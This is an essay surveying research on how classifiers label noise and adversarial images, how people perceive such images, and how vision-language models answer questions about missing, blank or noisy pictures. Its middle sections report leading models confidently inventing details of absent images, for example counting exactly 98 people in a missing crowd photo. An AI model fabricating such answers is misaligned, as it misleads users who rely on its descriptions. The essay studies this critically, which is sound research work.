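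With random alternatives, people again scored well above chance. The researchers then asked 20 other people to name what they saw, and used those answers to choose harder alternatives. With these, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. They agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they shared a way of sorting the pictures that differed from the networks'. Whether this counts against the proposal depends on what "resemblance" means, because the pictures looked more like their labels than like random objects, but even more like some other things.

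The two groups also disagree about why people miss so much. Zhou and Firestone point to the limits of human eyesight. Some perturbations are too small to change the value of a single pixel on a monitor, so nobody could decipher them. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same search produced some pictures that people could interpret and others that they couldn't, with no sign that the uninterpretable ones relied on finer detail. They add that networks also make mistakes when an object has a different colour or is turned to an odd angle, changes that people see perfectly well. The limits of eyesight therefore explain why people miss some perturbations, but not why they fail to interpret fooling images.

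### Above chance without recognition

Suppose a listener hears a muffled word through a wall and has to say whether it was "elephant" or "cup". The listener will usually get it right from the length of the word, without understanding it. If the choice is between "elephant" and "umbrella", the same listener will do little better than chance. Above-chance answers show that something in the sound depends on the word and that the listener can use it, as the information test requires, but they don't show that the listener recognised the word.

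Different abilities can also produce the same average. In the experiment with static, people would score roughly 29% if they could rule out four or five of the eight squares each time and guessed among the others, or if they recognised one or two of the eight and guessed blindly on the rest. Zhou and Firestone themselves think it unlikely that people recognised most of their pictures, in the sense of looking at one and having its name come to mind.

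"Humans can decipher adversarial images" compares the pictures to clouds. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without meaning that it appears to be one. A classifier can't make that distinction because it can only choose from a list of labels. The people in these experiments were limited in the same way, so a person who chose "bagel" for the blob was not mistaking it for a bagel. Perhaps the network wasn't either, but its output doesn't show whether it was. Thus, a high confidence score doesn't settle the question, since a person can be 99% sure that a cloud looks like a dog and still know it is a cloud.

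### Letters, faces and cars in pure noise

People can also find things in noise that nobody has adjusted. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people nothing but white noise in one experiment, and the people "firmly believed" that they saw the letter S. In a second experiment they saw a smile on a face. Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, explain how the method works. The experimenter says that half of the pictures contain a well-hidden S, though none does. The person answers yes or no to each picture, and the experimenter then computes

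c = (average of the "yes" pictures) − (average of the "no" pictures)

If the person says yes whenever the bright and dark pixels happen to match a remembered S slightly better than usual, those small matches add up and an S appears in c. Borji and Lin used the same idea when they averaged static based on networks' answers.

The match in any one picture is tiny. Schyns and colleagues describe a similar task with faces, in which each noise picture has 32 × 43 = 1,376 pixels. If an ideal observer compared each picture with a fixed template and said yes to half of them, the "yes" and "no" averages would differ at a typical pixel by only about 4% of the pixel's standard deviation. After 2,000 pictures, random variation in the averages is still about that large, and real people are less consistent than this observer. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations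 of faces* reports that noise-only experiments typically needed thousands of trials per person. Later researchers cut this to several hundred by adding the noise to a blurred face, which gives people a starting point.

The S is therefore a pattern in the person's answers and is only very faintly present in any picture. The method recovers the pattern that drove the answers, but it can't show whether the person experienced seeing a letter, since it works equally well on networks.

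Even the faint dependence on the noise can disappear when people search actively. In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) asked people to look for a target in white noise either actively or passively. The passive group's false sightings were related to how well the noise happened to match the target, but the active group's were not. Laflamme and Enns suggest that the active searchers were responding to the image in their memory. A network doing the same task behaved more like the passive group. An active searcher's report of an S in static therefore reflects the instructions and perhaps memory, rather than the static.

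There is little evidence that different people see the same thing in the same noise image. *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* reports an experiment in which seven people looked for faces in 402 slightly blurred noise images. It shows one image that six of them called a face, but we would expect one or two images with exactly six votes even if each person had said "face" to 30% of the images at random. Agreement is easier to find in the kind of pattern people respond to. According to *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, people who looked for faces in noise inside an oval outline responded to simple arrangements that fitted eyes, a nose and a mouth, but not to anything that fitted ears.

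White noise rarely contains anything as complicated as a car. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) therefore drew random values for the features that a computer vision system extracts from pictures, such as the directions of edges or the activity in a late layer of a trained network. A program then turned each list of features back into a picture. The researchers made 150,000 of these pictures and paid online workers to say whether they saw a car. They averaged the features of the "car" pictures and turned the result back into an image, which shows a blurred vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. Averages for other objects showed a rectangular television and a red fire hydrant with two arms.

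The templates also worked to some extent on real photographs. Vondrick and colleagues scored them by average precision, which measures how reliably a template ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. With network features, the television template scored 23.8, where chance was 2.6. The bottle template scored only 6.0, where chance was 4.5, perhaps because it favoured blue objects. So people's answers to noise contained information about what real televisions look like, just as networks' labels on static contained information about real objects in Borji and Lin's experiments.

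However, this noise is much less neutral than static. When the program turns random features into a picture, neighbouring pixels vary together and the picture contains shapes and smudges. The network that supplied some of the features had also trained on ImageNet photographs. That training can't fully explain the result, because the hydrant template also beat chance and hydrants weren't among the network's training categories. Still, the experiment doesn't show that people would find cars in ordinary static.

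People's categories also varied with where they lived. When Vondrick and colleagues asked workers to look for sports balls, the average from workers in India was a red ball, and the average from those in the United States was an orange or brown one. The researchers connect this with cricket in India and basketball and American football in the United States. Both groups had looked at noise from the same source, so the difference came from the people.

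### Noise that a network treats like a photograph

A network gives a fooling image the same label as real pictures of a class. Researchers can also make a noise image that matches much more closely, producing almost the same activity inside the network as one particular photograph. These images are called metamers, after an older term for colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light.

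To make a metamer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a photograph of, say, a bear through a network and recorded the activity at one layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. Later layers receive only what the chosen layer passes on, so they respond alike too, and the network also labels the adjusted noise "bear". They kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than the activities of two random training pictures match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

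To recognise a bear in any light, a network has to ignore some differences between pictures. If it ignores the same differences as people, its metamers of a bear photograph should still look like bears to people, even if the pixels differ. Feather and colleagues tested this by asking about 20 people per experiment to sort each picture into one of 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, partly because they closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell layer by layer, and for the last layers of ten standard networks it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Most of these last-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

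Late metamers remained just as unrecognisable when networks learned without labels or trained on repainted photographs, which force them to rely more on shape than on texture. Late metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words also sounded like noise to people.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network, so a difference between people and machines does not fully explain why its metamers fail the sharing test.

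But recognising a picture at first sight is harder than learning from thousands of them. Another network may still be able to learn from pictures it can't recognise, as one did from the similar noise pictures that Ilyas and colleagues matched to photographs.

Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations made its metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks, but training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help. Even with adversarial training, networks' late metamers were less recognisable than photographs. Having people choose from 16 options also inflates the results, since they can sometimes guess the category of a badly distorted picture. The most robust network didn't have the clearest metamers. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.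 Two versions of AlexNet were equally hard to fool, but the one designed to avoid distortion when it shrinks the picture had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the brain.

The search may have made the standard networks look worse than they are. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth pictures to the search, the metamers of a standard AlexNet became easier to recognise, though still harder than those of a robust network. How recognisable the pictures are depends partly on the search, as it did for those that Fort and Whitaker made with CLIP.

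People might have private metamers, pictures that one person would see as a bear but nobody else would. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, because their method requires a complete record of a system's activity and nobody has one for a human brain. They think such metamers aren't inevitable in a system that recognises things, since changes in design and training made them less common in networks. *MAME* describes a newer approach that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

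### Small changes that sway people a little

A perturbation might influence people even if they don't notice it. Dujmović and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people saw perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds. Participants were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the perturbation was designed to push a network towards answering "dog".

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They made two copies of a photograph, for example of an omelette. They perturbed one copy to push a group of networks towards classifying it as a cat, and the other to push them towards a different class. People could look at both copies for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like one. Neither looks like a cat, so only the perturbations could give people a reason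 to prefer one.

When the changes were at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People would reach 52% if they noticed a difference on one trial in 25 and guessed on the others. The effect was small but, with almost 400 people, statistically reliable. It grew with the size of the change and averaged about 6 percentage points over sizes from 2 to 16 steps.

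The omelette experiment changed the question to check whether people were responding to something simpler, such as a sharper or more damaged picture. People chose differently between the same two copies when they looked for the more cat-like one and when they looked for the other class, so a general preference for the clearer picture can't explain the result. In a related experiment, one copy had its perturbation flipped from left to right, which keeps the same amount of noise but moves it to the wrong places. People still favoured the unflipped copy. Even at 16 steps, they made few mistakes when asked what a photograph showed.

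Perturbations from transformers influenced people most, and people chose them over those from convolutional networks when they compared the two directly. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preference for a picture rose slightly with the strength of the edges in its perturbation. So people and networks may both be responding partly to faint contours. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both are sensitive to subtle regularities in natural pictures. That seems right, but a regularity that moves people's choices from 50% to 52% plays a very minor part in how they recognise a cat.

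### Larger changes that people can see

Perturbations from robust networks affect people much more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed people pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab. They measured a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 values. At lengths up to 30, random perturbations didn't affect people's answers, and perturbations from a standard network barely did.

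When a robust network guided perturbations of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, up to the same length, had no effect. The network had learned to resist perturbations of length 3, so its training didn't guarantee that larger ones would make sense to people.

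A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 140 if pixel values vary with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. The perturbed dog is therefore much closer to the original dog than to most other photographs. But spread evenly, a perturbation of this length changes every value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, ten times the smallest change in the omelette experiment. It adds parts of the new animal over the old one, often by reusing contours that are already there.

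Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as "wormholes" between categories and as possible bugs in human vision. The second description seems too strong for most of them. A person who sees a frog's eyes and mouth in a picture that used to show a dog, and has a moment to choose between "dog" and "frog", is reporting what the picture now shows. It is surprising that such a small change was enough and that a robust network could find it. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) also uses perturbed pictures, to change the activity of groups of neurons in high-level visual areas.

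The match between people and the network is still incomplete. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as long to change people's answers as often as it changed another robust network's. A network trained to resist perturbations of length 10 produced less disruptive ones than the network trained at length 3, so more robustness didn't always help. As the experiments by Reznik and colleagues showed, robust networks also agree poorly with people about pictures near the border between two categories.

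Gaziv and colleagues also started from uniform static instead of photographs. After a perturbation of length 30, people named the target animal 70% of the time, more often than when the image started as a photograph. Two random squares of static this size are about 158 apart, so a fairly small step is enough to turn static into something people will call a dog. Yet the researchers say that for some animals the finished pictures were often unconvincing. People were choosing from nine options, which may explain why they still picked the target so often. A faint dog in static only has to fit better than eight other labels that nothing in the picture supports, whereas in a photograph of a crab, people can also see the crab.

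## Vision-language models asked about scrambled and blank patches

The people who looked for a dog in altered static had to choose from nine categories, just as a classifier has to choose from its list. A vision-language model can write its own answer. It converts a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the words of a question to write a reply. Given a square of static, it could reply that there is nothing to see. But a question such as "What colour is the horse?" implies that there is a horse, and the model could answer "brown" without using the picture.

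### Face-like objects and their controls

*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six models on photographs of objects that look like faces, such as electrical sockets and wood grain. The main comparison used 400 face-like regions that people had seen as an animal, a cartoon or something else non-human. The researchers made three controls from each photograph: a crop of the background, the face-like region cut into an 8 by 8 grid with its tiles shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour.

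The models had to choose one of five words: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. In the reference wording, "human" meant "a human face" and "other" meant "none of the above". A second wording gave only the five words. A third added a hint that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. CLIP doesn't write answers, so it picked the category whose description best matched the picture. The table gives the share of "human" answers.

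| Model and wording | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, reference | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5, face hint | 96% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, reference | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, names only | 9% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, face hint | 81% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
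| SmolVLM, reference | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Smaller CLIP, reference | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| Smaller CLIP, four descriptions per category | 36% | 30% | 22% | 0% |

Under the reference wording, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called similar shares of the face-like regions human, so the controls were needed to tell the two models apart. When the face-like arrangement was removed, LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer less often and Qwen2-VL gave it more often. In a set made up half of face-like regions and half of patches of their average colour, every "human" answer from LLaVA-1.5 would come from a face-like region, while about two thirds of those from Qwen2-VL would come from plain patches.

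A high rate of "human" answers on a face-like region proves little if the model gives that answer as often when no face-like pattern is present. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of "human" answers on a control from the rate on the face-like region. Shuffled tiles keep the colours and local texture but not the arrangement, so they test whether the arrangement matters. Against this control, the difference is 34 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and −8 for Qwen2-VL. The plain patch control shows what a model answers when there is nothing to see.

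A low rate of "human" answers can also be misleading. SmolVLM rarely answered "human", but nearly all its "human" answers were for intact regions, and it answered "human" for 93% of photographs of real faces. It therefore separated real faces from face-like objects better than the other two models.

The short list of words doesn't fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches in a few words, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same kind of description when it was shown no picture. LLaVA-1.5 mostly described a wall, and SmolVLM a solid colour.

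### How the wording creates or removes the preference

When given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 showed no preference for face-like regions. Describing the categories as kinds of face created a strong preference, and the face hint removed it. The wider definition could explain why the model classified more face-like regions as human under the third wording, but not why it classified every plain patch as human.

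The wording also determined the default answer. Without a picture, Qwen2-VL answered "human" under the reference wording, wherever that word appeared in the list, but chose whichever word came last when the prompt gave only the names.

CLIP's results depended on the wording of the descriptions it compared with each image. Under the reference wording, the smaller CLIP labeled 86% of shuffled regions human, compared with 71% of real faces. The description for "other" was "none of the above", a phrase few pictures resemble, so CLIP rarely assigned images to that category. Chen and colleagues then wrote four descriptions for each category, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for "other". Most shuffled regions moved to "other", and intact regions became the most likely to be labeled human.

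Any preference for faces therefore depends on both the model and the question. The three models that wrote their own answers are small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model would name an object in static.

### Leading models with the picture missing

Larger models make a similar mistake when there is no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what number a car's licence plate showed. They sent the questions without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

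The invented details were specific but inconsistent. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

Instructing the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them, possibly because the instruction implied that there was some evidence. Responses acknowledged the missing picture more often in the companies' chat interfaces than in the developer interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed this advantage.

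The required answer format can also affect whether a model answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the charts from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 89% of the time under strict output rules, such as replying only with an integer, and 54% of the time under looser rules. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figure was about 34% in both cases. A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to decline, so it must pick an answer, as a classifier must.

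Explicitly permitting models to decline works much better than appealing to the evidence. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) asked 16 models about simulated physical events. Some questions were unanswerable because a wall hid the outcome, the video ended too soon, or the question made no sense for the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30% of these under ordinary instructions, and 83% when told to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. It wrongly declined only 4% of the answerable questions. Models typically noticed a flawed question about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

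Asking a model whether it needs the missing picture is less reliable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that restoring a missing input changed models' answers on a median of up to 70% of the examples in a task, but the models rarely predicted the change.

### Noise and black pictures

Showing a model noise is a different test from showing it no picture, because noise gives the vision component something to process. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) replaced photographs with random noise and kept the questions. Each question had five options, including "none of the above", which was now always correct. On average, 20 open models chose it 54% of the time. The rate ranged from 13% for VILA1.5, below the 20% expected from random guessing, to 91% for Qwen2.5-VL.

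When Tong and colleagues told the models to rely strictly on the visual evidence, the average rose to 66%, but the effect varied widely by model. InternVL3 rose from 38% to 89%, while DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 71% to 6%.

A model that rejects noise may still accept a wrong description of a photograph. When shown ordinary photographs that contained none of the listed objects or properties, Qwen2.5-VL chose "none of the above" only 32% of the time. Tong and colleagues also tested seven large or proprietary models on the photographs, though not on noise, and the best chose it 52% of the time. People chose it 68% of the time on a smaller sample.

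Qwen2.5-VL also did much worse on black pictures than on noise. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested the same 7-billion-weight version on questions paired with black or mismatched pictures. When the picture was black, the model answered as if it supported the question 74% of the time. It did so 38% of the time with a wrong picture of the same general kind, such as another chest X-ray, and 24% of the time with a picture from an unrelated field. Ahmed and colleagues didn't give the model a standard "none of the above" option, which may explain much of the contrast with noise, but the questions also differed.

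These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic judge that scored the answers counted more mirages than people did. Over all three kinds of unsuitable picture, the rate was lower for larger versions of the model, falling from 45% with 7 billion weights to 39% with 32 billion and 28% with 72 billion. Telling the smallest version to answer directly raised its rate to 90%. Telling it to abstain when necessary lowered the rate to 7%, but it then also refused 38% of questions about suitable pictures.

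### Why training doesn't teach models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. If a model ignores the pictures but otherwise learns as well as possible, its average loss exceeds the best achievable loss by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the picture. A model gains less by using the pictures when the answers are more predictable from the questions. Suppose the answer to "What colour is the sky?" is "blue" for 90% of the training pictures and "grey" for the rest, and the picture always shows which is right. A model that ignores the picture then loses only 0.47 bits of information per question, compared with a full bit for a yes-or-no question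 with evenly split answers.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with blank or unrelated pictures, so the training objective never penalises a confident answer to one. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL further only on suitable pictures, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%.

They then added black pictures with a refusal as the target answer. Mirages on black pictures disappeared, but the model still answered 92% of questions about wrong pictures as if they were the right ones. It had learned to refuse black pictures, much as the classifiers trained on one type of noise had learned to reject that type. Also including both kinds of wrong picture reduced the overall mirage rate to 6%, but the model then refused 22% of questions about suitable pictures, up from 2%.

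### Answers from the question and answers from the picture

The simplest way to test whether an answer came from language is to remove the picture and see if the model still gives the same answer. Qwen2-VL still answered that there was a person in a room, so its answer isn't evidence that the vision side had classified a patch of colour as "human".

In the noise experiment, VILA1.5 chose the correct answer for the original photograph 41% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The noise contained nothing about the photographs, so the model must have used clues in the questions and options. Such clues also help leading models. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 48% of one set of four-option questions without the pictures and 76% with them.

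GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the picture was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that it was working in a different mode, in which it no longer used some of the hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but they didn't examine the model's internal activity.

Other answers do depend on the picture. When asked an identically worded question about each, LLaVA-1.5 called a quarter of the shuffled regions human but none of the plain patches. Language alone can't produce that difference, so something in the shuffled texture must have contributed.

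CLIP comes closer to applying a category to noise. Chen and colleagues kept the mixture of coarse and fine detail in each face-like region but randomised the positions of the waves of light and dark, which destroys the face. Under the reference wording, both versions of CLIP called at least 96% of these scrambled pictures human. With four descriptions per category, the larger version still called 58% of them human, compared with 36% of the intact regions. CLIP's image encoder was evidently responding to something other than the layout of a face. But CLIP also matches pictures to gibberish, so a good match with "a human face" doesn't show that it detected one.

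Some answers could reflect either the model's prior associations or the noise itself. Qwen2.5-VL answered "grey" when asked the colour of the sky in a photograph that had been replaced with noise. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to associate skies with grey or blue. But uniformly random pixels are also grey on average, so the model could have been describing the noise.

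Language and vision may not be fully separate inside a model. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained simple readouts to recognise mirages from a model's internal activity and distinguished two mechanisms behind them. The wording can bias the answer directly, or the model can produce something like an internal image of what the question implies. An answer of the second kind would start from language, but the model's internal activity could then somewhat resemble its response to a picture.

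A model's internal activity may also reflect missing evidence that its answer leaves out. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo (2026) removed one essential part of an object from each of 452 photographs. Nine models detected that the part was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear readout of the internal activity separated edited from original photographs better than the model's answers did, although the readout may have detected traces of the editing.

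Pramono and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the model's internal activity as well as reading it. In the same model, a readout trained on one set of videos could often distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos in another. Strengthening or weakening the corresponding activity pattern made the model decline to answer more or less often. The information was therefore present in the model and could affect whether it answered, which meets Harding's criterion of use better than a readout alone would.

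A model's internal activity is a less dependable guide to whether an object it names is really in the picture. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods for detecting invented objects in captions. Models invent more objects towards the end of a caption, perhaps because they infer them from objects they have already named. Ranking objects only by how late they appeared scored 80.5 on average, compared with 81.3 for the best method and 50 for guessing. Much of the success of the methods that used internal activity came from catching inventions driven by language, so they might miss a horse that the vision side had found in static, especially if the model named it in the first few words.

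## Whether the network's category is meaningful, alien or only poor

A vision-language model may name a horse because the question mentioned one, but a classifier receives only the picture, so its label must come from the pixels and its weights. For each of the main cases, the table applies the three tests: whether the label carries information about the picture, whether other networks or people would sort pictures the same way, and whether the label could be wrong.

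| Case | Information | Shared by other networks | Shared by people | Could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, untrained network | A trace of the random weights | No | No | No |
| Face-selective units, untrained network | On the first pictures, mostly not on new ones | Similar units appear after other random starts | Only as far as the units pick out faces | No |
| Patterned fooling images | Yes, such as red stitching for "baseball" | 64% for the same design, 17% to 21% for different ones | 10% with 48 labels, against 2% by guessing | Disputed |
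| Ordinary static, trained network | Faint, but enough for a weak classifier of photographs | Doubtful: two digit networks favoured different digits | Untested | Disputed |
| Static adjusted by a search, standard network | Unclear | Mostly no, for noise matched to a photograph | No better than chance in the closest test | Disputed |
| Static adjusted by a search, robust network | Yes, where an animal is visible | More than for standard networks | 70% with nine options | Yes, where an animal is visible |
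| Perturbed photographs | Yes, from patterns people can't see | Often, if training used labels | Barely: 52%, against 50% by guessing | Yes |
| Plain patch, vision-language model | None, if the answer is the same without a picture | No: three models described three different things | No | Yes |

An untrained network's label on static is close to meaningless by every test. Training changes the information column more than any other. The squares of static that a trained network gives the same label contain a faint trace of real objects, so the label does pick out something.

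Networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Networks trained with labels often use the same hidden patterns in perturbed photographs, but these patterns hardly affect people's choices. Static does well in every column only after a robust network has reshaped it until an animal is visible, and by then it is arguably a picture of an animal.

Experiments alone are not enough to fill in the last column. For static, someone first has to decide what "horse" means when this network returns it.

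### "Horse" or "horse or static"

Suppose a unit in a network responds strongly to photographs of horses and to certain squares of static. All its responses so far fit two descriptions. A strong response could mean "horse", in which case the responses to static are errors, or it could mean "horse or static of this kind", in which case none of them are.

If a signal means whatever reliably sets it off, it can never be wrong. A smoke alarm that burnt toast also reliably sets off would mean "fire or toast", so going off over toast would not be an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor raised it against Fred Dretske's attempt to explain meaning in terms of information.

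More examples won't settle the matter, because the same examples can fit more than one concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this problem with W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. Some units look disjunctive, such as those Räz mentions that respond to a mix of cats and cars, possibly because this lets a network fit more concepts into limited space. Later layers can still tell cats from cars by combining such a unit with others, so the network as a whole needn't have a category "cat or car". But when a network labels both horses and static "horse", no later layer separates them.

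Dretske answered by looking at how the signal acquired its meaning. During learning, a teacher makes sure that the signal occurs with the right thing, and the signal can go wrong only afterwards. Fodor objected that a misleading case would also have set off the signal during learning if one had turned up, so learning never tied the signal to the right thing alone.

A classifier's training has the same gap. Each horse photograph pushed the "horse" share up and each frog photograph pushed it down. The training set contained no static, so a rule for "horse" and a rule for "horse or static of this kind" would have done equally well on every photograph. Adding static to the training set would close the gap only for the kind of static added.

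The network's training history still helps explain why it responds to static as it does. Training strengthened its response to certain patterns because they helped it classify photographs, and static gets a label when it happens to contain those patterns. That is how Borji and Lin's averages of static came to look like digits. The response to static therefore seems to be a by-product of learning to recognise real objects. This doesn't explain how an untrained network responds, or whatever the random starting weights still contribute after training.

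The designers' intentions don't settle whether the network is wrong to label static "horse". They wanted it to recognise horses, and static isn't a horse, which makes the label wrong. But they also required an answer and left "none of these" off the list, so the network did what they built it to do. Nor are their intentions enough to give the output its meaning. The designers named one output "horse" before training, when anyone could have swapped that name with "frog" without changing anything else. If intentions were enough, the untrained network's output would already mean "horse", and the network would just be very bad at finding horses.

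A third answer is that the label's meaning depends on how people or machines use it. In a phone app that sorts pictures into albums, static in the horse album is a mistake because the owner wants horses there. It would not be a mistake for an engineer who used the same network to turn noise into arbitrary labels. The meaning then varies between products even though the weights are the same. That may be the right result for a tool, but it leaves open what category the network itself has. Looking at use is more helpful for inner units, because later layers use their output, whereas no part of the network uses the final label.

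Fodor himself proposed that mistaken uses of a label depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. This works surprisingly well for static. Hein and colleagues trained away a network's confidence on blurred noise without harming its accuracy on photographs, so the response to horses can survive without the response to noise. The response to noise probably does depend on the response to horses. If the trainers had swapped the labels "horse" and "frog", the static that now gets "horse" would presumably have got "frog". So on Fodor's proposal, the label means "horse" and the network misapplies it to static.

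The label could also mean "has the pattern of brightness that horse photographs tend to have", which would be true of both the photographs and the static. The network's responses to both depend on that pattern, so Fodor's comparison can't rule out this reading. It is a more serious rival to "horse" than "horse or static" is, because it describes what the two kinds of picture have in common.

### A label because there had to be one

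The simplest view is that the network labels static because it must choose from a list of labels with no option to decline. People also pick a label when they have to, as they did with the faint animals in altered static, and a forced answer of "bagel" would not show that a person had a strange concept of bagels.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses a version of this defence by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who argues that a short list of labels makes the comparison with people unfair because the network can't qualify or explain its answer. Boge replies that the adversarial pictures people have deciphered are a selected group, closer to human recognition than the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that people and networks see much the same thing, but it doesn't show that forced choice is unimportant.

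A better objection is that forced choice explains why the network gives a label but not why it gives that particular one. Squares of static with the same label did not average to an even grey, as they would have if they had nothing in common. Forced choice also can't explain the errors on perturbed photographs, because the correct label was on the list and the network had chosen it for the original photograph. The view fits untrained networks very well, but for trained ones it explains little beyond the lack of a "none of these" answer.

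### A category of its own

If the choice of label isn't arbitrary, it might follow a real category that people don't have. The best evidence comes from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned from hidden patterns to classify untouched photographs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, takes this result to show that networks learn non-human concepts alongside human ones. For example, a texture typical of sweaters may be an excellent clue that people ignore because other clues are easier to see from a distance. Freiesleben speculates that many more concepts useful for prediction alone are probably unused by people than used.

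Boge gives another reason to take unfamiliar categories seriously. One network learned to predict how a damped pendulum would swing, and two of its units came to track the strength of the restoring force and the damping, though nobody had given it those concepts. The researchers recognised this because they already knew which quantities to plot against the units. If a network tracked a useful quantity that no physicist had named, nobody would know what to plot. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Unlike the horse, the network really would have found the answer, but people would be unable to understand it.

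Yet Boge rejects the idea that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. If a criminal on the run got past a police officer by putting on a tiny amount of make-up, we would think something had gone wrong with the officer, not that the officer had an alien concept of the criminal.

The comparison assumes that the change was small for the observer as well as for us. If a tracking dog loses a man because he switched soaps, the change was large for the dog, even though the man's friends would never notice it. Perturbations that alter patterns shared by many networks may be like the soap. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and almost no others, are more like the make-up. So Boge's argument counts against some of the supposed alien categories but not others.

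The answer also depends on what counts as a concept. Boge wants concepts to be fairly stable, to change with experience and to combine with other concepts. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a threat and sometimes as a hunting partner seems to combine its concepts in this way. Boge argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in some tasks but fail in others where a real concept would still work. Classifying static seems to be one of the tasks where they fail. If Boge is right, a proxy has no meaning of its own to misapply, so there may be no fact about whether the label means "horse" or "horse or static".

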